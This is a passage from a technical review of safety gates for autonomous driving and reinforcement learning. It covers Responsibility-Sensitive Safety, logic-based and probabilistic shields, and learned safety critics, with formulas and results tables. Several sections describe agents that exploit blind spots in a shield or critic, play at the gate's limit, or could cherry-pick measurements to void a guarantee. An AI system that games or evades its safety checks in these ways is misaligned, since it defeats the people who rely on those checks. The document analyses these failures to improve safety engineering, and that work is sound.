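Their broader objection is that nobody knows the true values of b and B. Tyres, brake temperature and the road surface all affect braking, and the leader may brake on a cleared strip of road while the follower's tyres are on ice. Cornering uses grip that the car needs for braking. On a downhill slope of 10 per cent, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off both cars' braking, which would raise the safe distance from the 86 metres above to roughly 115. Sensors add errors too, and there is always some chance that a run of bad readings causes a crash.

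Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances at 25 m/s with a half-second response time. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g (about 6 m/s²) or more and the leader can brake at up to 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the follower is on ice and the leader has good grip, it is about 700 metres. A car that always kept the worst-case distance would be impractical on a dry road.

Defenders of the formula respond by using different parameters in different conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested separate values for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel, develop the idea by dividing driving conditions into many small segments, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill. Engineers prove that the car is safe under the worst values in each segment, and the car switches segments as conditions change.

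This makes the distances practical, but the proof no longer covers whether the car has picked the right segment. That still has to be shown, as a matter of probability, and Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics to future work. Researchers have taken a similar approach to sensing. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "perception contracts", which set bounds on a neural network's errors that a safety proof can use. The assurance that the network stays within those bounds is statistical. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *proveably safe self driving cars* favoured the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", which fits RSS well.

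### Switching between two controllers

The RSS guarantee holds only if the car carries out the proper response. Hasuo describes a way to ensure this with two controllers. A complex controller, which may contain neural networks, normally drives the car. When an RSS condition is about to fail, a switch gives control to a simple controller, which carries out the proper response. The switch returns control to the complex controller when the distance is safe again. Engineers then need to prove only that the switch and the simple controller work.

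An agent that settles at this gate's limit is safe if the parameters are correct, but it has no margin for error in them.

Each scenario also needs its own rule, with its own proof, and the number of scenarios is huge. When no rule applies, the complex controller drives unsupervised.

### RSS distances in a reward

The group behind the 2024 review of driving rewards has also put RSS into a reward, where its guarantee no longer holds. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, surround the car with an ellipse-shaped risk field:

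penalty = [((|d_x| − c_x)/r_x)^p + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^q + 1]⁻⁴

Here d_x and d_y are the distances between the centres of the two vehicles, along and across the road, and c_x and c_y are the distances at which the vehicles would touch. The radii r_x and r_y are the desired clearances. The exponents p and q are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more.

The reward uses two equally weighted penalties. One has fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other takes its clearances from a version of RSS extended to cover more kinds of sideways movement. For two cars in a lane at 4 m/s, the published parameters give an RSS clearance of 4.7 metres. The RSS penalty is 0.06 at that gap and 0.78 at half that gap.

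As printed, the formula fails for a car directly behind another. If both are 1.9 metres wide, the sideways fraction with the fixed clearance is −3.8, and squaring it reduces the penalty to almost nothing. The program presumably treats negative values as zero, since the penalty is highest at the point of contact according to the text.

The test took place in the CARLA simulator, at junctions without traffic lights. The agents trained at seven junctions and then drove at three new ones. Their reward limited speed to 6 m/s. All of them received penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The fairest comparison is between the complete reward and the same reward without the risk term:

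| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road, without → with | Reached the goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

Collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, which matches the "21%" in the paper's summary and is a cut of about two fifths relative to the earlier rates. However, the share of drives that ended off the road rose by nearly 10 points, which offset almost half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. The reward deducts 50 points for leaving the road and about 42 for a collision at 4 m/s, so this failure isn't a blind spot in the reward.

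The result also provides little evidence about RSS. For vehicles on crossing paths, which make a junction difficult, the second penalty uses a two-dimensional TTC instead, with the same 7-second limit as the 2019 car-following reward. No agent was trained with only one of the two penalties, so we don't know how much each contributed to the improvement. Even the best agent crashed in a fifth of its drives.

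### Searching for crashes that the car should have avoided

RSS can also direct a search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a search agent controls the surroundings of a simulated car and learns to make it crash, with a penalty for unlikely events. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The agent controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors, while the car followed a standard hand-written driving model.

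With the ordinary reward, the search agent mostly found crashes that were not the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. Corso and colleagues therefore changed the reward to count a crash only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the time. They assumed a response time of zero because the simulated car reacted without delay.

They then sampled 1,000 attempts from each trained search agent. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded crash, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time. In one crash, the car never stopped for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it because of sensor noise, a fault that engineers can fix.

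This search relies on RSS to decide when the car is to blame. Corso and colleagues show another simulated crash in which the car braked hard but still struck the pedestrian with its front corner. The car's behaviour was proper under RSS at every step, so the modified search would discard that crash. If the RSS rules or their parameters are too lenient, the search would discard the crashes that reveal the problem.

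### Learning the assumptions from drivers

RSS fixes by hand what each driver must do and may expect. Two projects tried to learn this from recorded driving.

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a control barrier function, which combines a measure h that is positive while the cars are safe with a limit on how fast h may fall as it approaches zero. Both cars affect h, so the method has to divide responsibility for keeping it positive. Each car gets half by default, and a neural network trained on traffic in Boston adjusts the shares to the scene. The network learned, for example, that a car behind carries more responsibility than the car in front.

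Their theorem states that h never becomes negative if the adjustments add up to zero or more and every car does its share. But training penalises negative sums without ruling them out, and the gate they tested could relax its limits when no action satisfied them all, so the theorem doesn't cover the system in the experiment. The measure also has a familiar weakness, because it is the smallest distance there would be between the cars within one second if they kept the same speed and direction, minus 0.4 metres. The tailgating car therefore counts as safe with 9.6 metres to spare.

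Cosner and colleagues tested the gate on a deliberately aggressive driving program in 120 simulated scenes. The safety violation rate was 0.83 per cent with the learned shares and 2.5 per cent with equal shares. Those rates correspond to one scene and three, so the difference could be chance. A gate designed for worst-case behaviour by other drivers also had a rate of 0.83 per cent, but its car covered 6 per cent less distance and spent almost three times as long off the road.

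In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) keep more of the proof. They use collision-free motorway driving to learn which manoeuvres a reasonable driver makes near another car. A program then works backwards from every possible collision to find the states in which the other driver could force a crash within two seconds using only those manoeuvres. Unlike a full worst-case calculation, this method does not treat every car in the next lane as a threat, and it marks as safe about 12 per cent of the states that the full calculation marks as unsafe.

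The worst-case reasoning is still exact for the two modelled cars, but it now depends on limits fitted to drivers who didn't crash. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance no longer holds if a driver exceeds those limits, and suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behaviour.

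## Shields: blocking actions that break a written rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety needs a separate rule and proof for each traffic scenario. With a shield, engineers write a rule and a model of the surroundings, and a program works out which actions are safe in each state of that model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning.

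### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Engineers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". The simplest safety rule is therefore "always not in collision":

G ¬collision

Rules can also govern the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing it is

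G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The agent's task is to save energy, and it must learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield's model leaves out the heater and includes only the flows that matter for the rule. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out.

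The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows:

1. It combines the state of the tank with the state of the rule, such as how long the valve has been closed. This gives 602 states.
2. It removes every state that breaks the rule.
3. It removes every state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove.
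4. In each remaining state, it permits the actions that can lead only to other remaining states.

Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. From 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so after the level has run low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

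Step 3 lets the shield act early. If a car is heading for a cliff, the program removes every state from which the car can no longer stop, so the shield forces the car to brake well before the edge.

### Conditions of the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, as long as the model covers everything the real environment can do. The proof doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, so nobody needs to analyse its neural network. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is certain to prevent.

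*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for rules that only forbid certain states, the probabilities in the model don't matter as long as it includes every transition that can really happen. If even one is missing, the proof no longer applies. For example, if the tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres a second but the model left that out, the shield could allow the inlet to open at 93 litres and the tank could overflow.

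The 2017 construction permits every action after a departure from its model. The shield only has to work where the model is correct, so the construction counts any departure as a win for the controller.

The rule can also have omissions. In one experiment with Seaquest, a video game about a submarine that rescues divers, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface. Neither covered the objects that the submarine must avoid or destroy. The agent never broke the rules, but it scored no better than without the shield.

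### Shields that calculate probabilities

In many environments no action is perfectly safe, so a shield of this kind would block every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020). They tested it on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They used games in small mazes to estimate how likely a ghost is to turn each way.

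For each action a in state s, a program calculates risk(s, a), the probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps if the agent takes action a and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield permits the action if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

The engineer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield permits only the safest action. At 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at 0 it permits everything.

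The limit of k steps, called the horizon, has three justifications. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to compare actions. Errors in the model also build up with each step, and computing time grows exponentially with the horizon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a two-player version of Snake, looking 17 steps ahead took under a second, but 20 steps sometimes took about three seconds.

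The guarantee is weaker than before. The safest action under the model is always available, but the agent does not have to take it. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad but permitted choices may break the rule with high probability.

### Dead ends beyond the horizon

Suppose a shield looks 10 steps ahead and the agent comes to a dead-end corridor 15 squares long, with an equally fast pursuer two squares behind. If the agent goes in, the pursuer will catch it after about 17 steps. The pursuer can't catch it within 10 steps, so the shield gives the corridor a risk of zero, the same as an open route, and permits both.

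About seven moves later, capture within 10 steps is certain whatever the agent does. Every action now has a risk of 1, so none is worse than the best available and the shield blocks nothing. It also blocked nothing at the entrance, when blocking would have helped.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. That would cover a single corridor, but a trap can extend over several. In Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues used a 10-step horizon and recorded how many games the agent won while it was training:

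| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

They explain that with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in every maze. Its short lookahead did cause real failures, but the experiment did not test whether training made the agent more likely to end up surrounded, so it is not evidence that the agent learned to exploit this limit.

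### When every action is risky

A relative limit permits more danger as the situation gets worse. How much more depends on the form of the limit. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, compare the chances of staying safe instead of the risks, and permit an action if its chance is at least 95 per cent of the best available. A third option is a fixed limit, with the safest action as a fallback when every action exceeds it. The three rules permit the following risks:

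| Risk of the safest action | Up to twice the lowest risk (δ = 0.5) | At least 95% of the best chance of safety | Fixed limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 20% | 14.5% | safest action only |
| 40% | 80% | 43% | safest action only |

The first rule is strictest when risks are low, which is when strictness matters least. It blocks an action with a 0.3 per cent risk when the alternative has a 0.1 per cent risk, yet lets the agent choose an 80 per cent chance of disaster over a 40 per cent one. The second rule prevents that choice but allows a 5 per cent risk even when a perfectly safe action exists. An agent that took an independent 5 per cent risk at each of 20 decisions would have only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

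The fixed limit gives the most sensible result in the bottom row, but the agent still faces a 40 per cent risk. No gate can do better by that point, and only a longer horizon might have kept the agent out of the situation.

### The Snake experiments

Könighofer and colleagues used Snake to study what an agent learns with a shield in place. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. A head-on collision is a tie. The rule was that the agent's snake must never hit the other snake or its own body. While the snake moved along a corridor, the shield calculated the risk of each turn at the next crossing.

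The main experiments used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained agents for 270,000 steps in four ways:

- without a shield,
- with a shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1 per cent,
- with the same shield and a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action,
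- with the penalty and a lenient shield that blocked only risks above 50 per cent.

One set of rewards was chosen to encourage recklessness. The agent received 100 points for winning, including by cutting off its opponent, and only 10 for an apple. It lost 100 points for a defeat and 50 for a tie.

During training, all three shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1 per cent shield:

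| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents were about equally good, and none lost a game through a collision. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won the most games. It won 43 fewer than it had with the shield on, while the agent trained behind the plain 1 per cent shield won 208 fewer.

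Wins are an indirect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose by eating its apples too slowly. But the researchers also counted collisions at regular intervals during training, with the shield switched off, and the agent trained without a shield learned to avoid them best. The same pattern held for a more cautious agent, which got larger rewards for apples and none for cutting off the opponent. In that experiment, the agent trained with both the strict shield and penalties had considerably fewer collisions than the other shielded agents. The results don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences between the shielded agents may be due to chance.

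### Why shielded agents learn less about danger

An agent corrects its estimate for an action by taking the action and seeing what follows. Suppose the network wrongly estimates 20 points for crossing in front of the other snake and 15 for turning away. The shield blocks the crossing, so the agent turns away and improves its estimate for turning. The estimate for crossing stays at 20, so the agent crosses once the shield is gone.

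When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer must decide which action gets the reward. If the reward goes to the action the agent proposed, the agent can learn to rate an unsafe action as the best choice, because the shield always replaced it with a safe one during training. Alshiekh and colleagues anticipated this problem and concluded that the shield must stay on after training.

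Penalties for blocked actions only partly solved the problem, even though they lower the estimate without a crash. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to a turn that might lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the collision. Lack of practice probably matters too, since a strictly shielded agent is rarely in the positions just before a collision and has little chance to learn how to escape them.

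This dependence on a gate differs from exploitation, which requires a blind spot. In Snake, the shield rated the dangers correctly and prevented every collision while it was on. The failures appeared only after it was removed, and a better risk formula would not have prevented them. To tell the two problems apart, testers can run the agent with the gate on. If the accidents stop, the agent depends on the gate. Accidents that continue, and that have become more common through training, show that the agent has learned to exploit a blind spot in the gate.

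With the reckless rewards, all three shielded agents concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. They had learned to play near the limit that the shield enforced, which comes closer to exploitation and is safe only as long as the shield's model is accurate.

### Fading the shield out or keeping it on

Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield gradually. They trained agents on six small grid tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding traps, in which the agent could see only part of its surroundings. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six tasks:

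| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The agent already behaves well by the time the shield fades, and only occasionally takes an action that the shield would have blocked and experiences the result.

In these grids, even removing the shield suddenly left the agent safer than training without one, the opposite of the result in Snake. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. Rewards were rare, and many unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded snake had learned to play well. These results therefore don't show that fading out the shield would have worked in Snake, where nobody reports trying it.

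Fading also requires some real violations (27 in this case), which are acceptable in a simulator but not for a car on a public road. Carr and colleagues recommend fading mainly where a shield is overcautious and breaking the rule would be unfortunate rather than dangerous.

The other option is to keep the shield on permanently, as Könighofer and colleagues advise. Safety then depends on the shield working every time, because the agent may have learned little about avoiding unsafe actions itself. A shield that calculates risks while the agent is moving must finish before the agent's next decision. Theirs has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so they suggest using it only where the agent can safely wait for the result.

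### The method in 2026

Shielding has been studied far more than it has been used. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the difficulty of writing the models. They released TempestPy, a library that computes a shield and connects it to standard training software in a few lines of code.

TempestPy uses a fixed risk limit and falls back on the safest actions when no action meets the limit, which avoids the worst results of a relative limit. It can also calculate risk over unlimited time, so it can detect dead ends of any length if the world is small enough. Engineers who don't trust their probabilities can have it calculate risk as if other agents always made the most harmful move.

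In one demonstration, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. With a shield set to a risk limit of 1 or 0.1 per cent, it fell in only a few times during training and soon earned high rewards. An unshielded agent also came to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training, which a reward curve alone would not have shown.

The program lists every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small worlds. Someone also has to write the model and a function that converts the agent's observations into states of that model. In the demonstrations, the software generated the model directly from the game, so the two were guaranteed to match. Those tests therefore can't show how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

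### Shields built from learned models

If nobody can write the model, a program can try to learn it from the agent's experience. Tappler and colleagues began with a shield that permitted every action. After every 1,000 episodes, their program built a new model from all the recorded moves and computed a new shield with a horizon of two steps. The agents had to cross 24 grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits.

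During training, the program treated actions the agent had never tried as harmless, because otherwise the shield would have blocked all exploration. For permanent use after training, Tappler and colleagues propose treating every untried action as a violation of the rule.

In many of the larger worlds, the shielded agents learned faster and fell into fewer pits. In one mid-sized world, they began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as many as unshielded agents needed. In another type of world, where the best routes ran farther from the pits, the shield made hardly any difference. But at first every agent fell into pits constantly. Tappler and colleagues state that they can't enforce absolute safety, because the agent must experience some violations before the program can learn what to block.

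Newer methods recover part of the guarantee in statistical form. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model with a range of possible probabilities and computes a shield for the worst case. The shield keeps the real system within its risk limit "with high confidence" during and after training, and can permit more actions as the data improve. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates its shield continually, and has to balance safety against the need for data on actions that the current shield blocks.

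A statistical guarantee can create a gap for the agent to exploit. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) estimates unknown quantities from measurements while the agent is running. An agent that could see past measurements might learn to engage in "cherry-picking", relying on them only when they happened to look favourable, and the error bounds would then no longer hold. The designers hide past measurements from the agent for this theoretical reason, not because an agent had already exploited the gap.

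*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) offers the weakest guarantee. Its shield is a list of disastrous actions, each stored with the state in which an agent took it. A whole fleet can share the list, and no agent that uses it repeats an entry. But the shield doesn't prevent the first instance of each mistake. In a continuous environment such as a road, exactly the same state almost never recurs, so a stored entry rarely applies.

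The list also has to include the right action. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. Blocking the last step would not help, because the mistake was entering the chain. They assume the agent is told which action was at fault, and suggest that a simulator or human accident investigators could identify it.

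## Safety critics learned from failures

Unlike a shield, a learned safety critic can work without a model of the surroundings. Developers mark the recorded moments when something went wrong, and a neural network learns to predict how likely the agent is to reach such a moment. Developers only have to recognise that a robot has fallen, not describe how it loses its balance. This kind of critic learns from the failures themselves, whereas the scorers that driving teams trained on the PDM Score learned from a formula's output.

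### From failure labels to a risk score

Let c be 1 if the present state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the episode. The risk of taking action a in state s adds up the chances of failing now, one step later, two steps later and so on, with a discount for delay:

Q(s, a) = P(failure now) + γ·P(failure after 1 step) + γ²·P(failure after 2 steps) + …

With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever failing. Everything after the first term is γ times the same sum, calculated from the next step. If the present state is already a failure, nothing follows it, so a factor of 1 − c removes the rest:

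Q = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q′]

Q′ is the risk of the next action in the next state, and E is the average over what may happen next. The equation has the same form as the one for rewards in Klassen's proof, except that the next action is the one the agent's own policy would choose, not the best available. The risk therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as the situation. For example, a narrow ledge is more dangerous for an agent that stumbles than for one that walks steadily.

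The network begins with arbitrary estimates. For each recorded step, the program moves the estimate on the left of the equation towards the value on the right. The estimate is 1 for a state in which the robot has fallen. It moves towards γ for the action that led there and towards γ² for the action before that, so information about the fall spreads backwards through the recordings. Each step needs only a label for whether it was a failure, and few steps are. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) began training the critic for one robot-arm task with 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were failures.

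### SQRL: filtering the agent's actions

Three designs from 2020 put this equation to different uses. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, wanted an agent to make its mistakes where they do little harm. Their method, SQRL, works as follows:

1. The agent practises an easier version of its task where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator. The program regularly collects fresh episodes and trains the critic on them.
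2. At each step, the program samples several actions from the policy and discards those that score above a threshold. During practice it prefers actions just below the threshold, because they show most clearly where the boundary lies.
3. The agent then learns the real task with the critic as a gate. If every sampled action scores too high, it takes the one with the lowest score. A penalty in the training objective also steers the policy away from risky actions.

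All the tests were simulations. An agent walking to a goal past two lava pits failed in about 1 per cent of episodes. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. A robotic hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but did the task better without the critic.

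Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk of failure stays below the threshold throughout the second phase. The proof assumes that the critic is exact for everything the agent has experienced, that the practice data cover everything it will meet, and that any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. It also assumes that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. They make these assumptions only for the analysis, not for the experiments. The last assumption is false for anything with momentum, because just before a fast car hits a wall, no action prevents the impact. A shield removes such states from its model in advance, but SQRL relies on the critic having learned to give a high score to the actions that lead to them.

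### Recovery RL: handing over to a second policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues divide the work between a task policy, which pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy, which pursues only a low risk score:

1. Engineers record failures on purpose, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.
2. The program trains the critic and the recovery policy on these recordings.
3. When the agent starts learning its task, the task policy proposes an action at each step. If the action scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
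4. The critic and both policies go on learning from the results.

When the recovery policy takes over, the program credits the outcome to the action the task policy proposed. Without this rule, the agent rarely completed its task. But Alshiekh and colleagues warned about this arrangement for shields, so the gate has to stay on after training.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with other methods on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target past obstacles using only camera images. They measured task successes per violation. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot, where each method had three runs. Most of the competing methods, including SQRL, started from the same pre-trained critic, so the way the agent used the score must account for much of the gain.

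They also checked whether the critic had raised the alarm before each violation that still occurred. The ranges cover two versions of the recovery policy:

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|
| Pulling a block out from among others | 95–98% |
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Maze, seen only through images | 58–72% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
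| Surgical robot | 0% |

These figures leave out every danger that the gate averted and count an alarm that came too late as a detection, so they don't measure the critic's coverage. When the system failed in the first two tasks, the critic had usually noticed the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation that occurred.

### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating on purpose

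If a critic is bound to make errors, a designer can try to push them in the safe direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the training error that the network minimises:

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions)

Minimising this term raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy now favours and lowers it for actions in the recordings. The two effects roughly cancel for an action that is common in both, but an untried action gets only the increase. The engineer sets the strength of this bias by choosing α.

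The agent alternates between acting and learning:

1. The program sets a threshold from the permitted failure rate, minus the failure rate in the previous round.
2. At each step it samples up to 100 actions and looks for one below the threshold.
3. After a round of episodes, it trains the critic with the extra term and then updates the policy. The policy may change only slightly each time and pays a penalty for estimated risk.

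In step 2 as published, the program takes the action with the lowest score of the 100, whether or not any score is below the threshold. The threshold therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the permitted failure rate affects it only through the penalty. Picking the lowest score also favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated, which makes the deliberate bias more useful.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues simulated two navigation tasks with traps, two tasks in which a robot arm pushed a block, and a walking four-legged robot. Over four training runs, failure rates were up to 50 per cent lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and task reward was similar or better. Failures still occurred when the permitted rate was zero. The critic is inaccurate early in training, and an agent that learns only from failures has to fail a few times before it can learn to avoid them.

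Their main theorem limits the probability of failure after each update. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

χ is the permitted rate, ζ the sampling error, Δ the average overestimation and δ the limit on how far the policy may change. The last quantity, ε, is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. Suppose γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01. The final term is then about 1,400ε, so unless ε is below 0.0007, the term alone exceeds 1, and only a large enough overestimation can bring the limit back to a useful value. Since Δ is an average, the critic can also underestimate the risk in some states without contradicting the theorem.

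### Settings that people still choose

In one of the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.3. An action certain to lead to a crash in five steps scores 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the gate blocks it, but one certain to lead to a crash in six steps scores 0.26 and passes. A one-in-three chance of crashing on the next step scores about the same, because the discounted score combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen.

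| Design and task | γ | Threshold | Farthest certain crash that the gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default settings | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps away |
| Recovery RL, first navigation task | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps away |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps away |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps away |

The last column already assumes a perfect critic, so more training data would not increase its values. If a robot needs eight steps to stop, a gate that reacts five steps ahead reacts too late, as with the corridor that was longer than a shield's horizon. Raising γ extends the critic's horizon, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that high values spread the estimated risk over so much of the surroundings that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. None of the three studies tested whether agents learn to use the gap beyond the threshold.

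People also define what the labels count as a failure. In the block-pulling tasks, a violation meant that a block had tilted by at least 15 degrees, so a tilt of 14 degrees counted the same as none. On the surgical robot, a neural network used the joint positions and other readings to classify whether the arm had touched an obstacle, and the critic could learn that network's mistakes. A definition of failure is much easier to write than a formula for danger because it only has to describe how an accident ends, but a critic can't warn of harm that the definition leaves out.

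### Missing failures and changed behaviour

Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that a safety critic needs many examples of failure, but every failure the agent produces is one the critic did not prevent. Records of earlier failures help only while the machine stays the same. If a motor loses power, for example, the same states still count as failures, but different behaviour leads to them.

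One remedy is to train the critic on records from many variants of an environment, so that it can adapt to a new variant with 10 to 100 times less data. In simulation, this cut violations in unfamiliar variants by up to half. The training prepares the critic for changes like those in the records, but there is no reason to expect the critic to recognize a kind of failure that no record contains.

A critic can also become inaccurate when the agent's behaviour changes. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the data include a clumsy early policy, even a careful action looks risky, because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic mainly on recent, filtered behaviour. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that data gathered by a different policy can also lead a critic to underestimate the current policy's risk. According to the same paper, such errors matter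 more for safety than for reward. An agent choosing between actions only needs reward estimates that rank them correctly, but a safety estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the program compares it with a fixed limit.

### Errors that the agent seeks out

Even random errors in a critic become dangerous once an agent optimises against it. Suppose ten actions each carry a true risk of 0.3, and the critic estimates each one at either 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the lowest of the ten estimates is almost always 0.2. An agent that looks for low risk will choose an action with that estimate and underestimate its risk. The update rule then carries the underestimate back to earlier actions, and *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it can build up into a large bias.

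Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, studied algorithms that limit the total cost of an episode instead of the chance of a single failure. They compared the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. For both algorithms they tested, the estimates were consistently too low during training. They argue that high-cost states then look safe and attract the agent, which would explain the frequent violations. The comparison comes close to measuring exploitation of the critic's errors, and the error was in the predicted direction, but it doesn't isolate how far the agent moved towards states that the critic misjudged.

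An engineer can look for the gaps in a hand-engineered score before training because they stay fixed, whereas a learned critic's gaps move every time the network updates.

The usual defence against underestimating risk is to make the estimates pessimistic. Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher risk estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains a larger group and uses an upper limit on their estimates. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states that the agent has visited and add an extra cost near them, which reduced violations without much loss of reward. However, in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) still name biased cost estimates as a cause of violations in methods that reuse old data.

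### Bresa: checking during the movement

The critics in SQRL and Recovery RL score an action once, before it starts. A robot arm may then drift off course or hit something that has moved, which is the mismatch between scored and executed motion that also affected the PDM Score. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025), in *Bresa*, address it by running the critic inside the fast loop that controls the arm:

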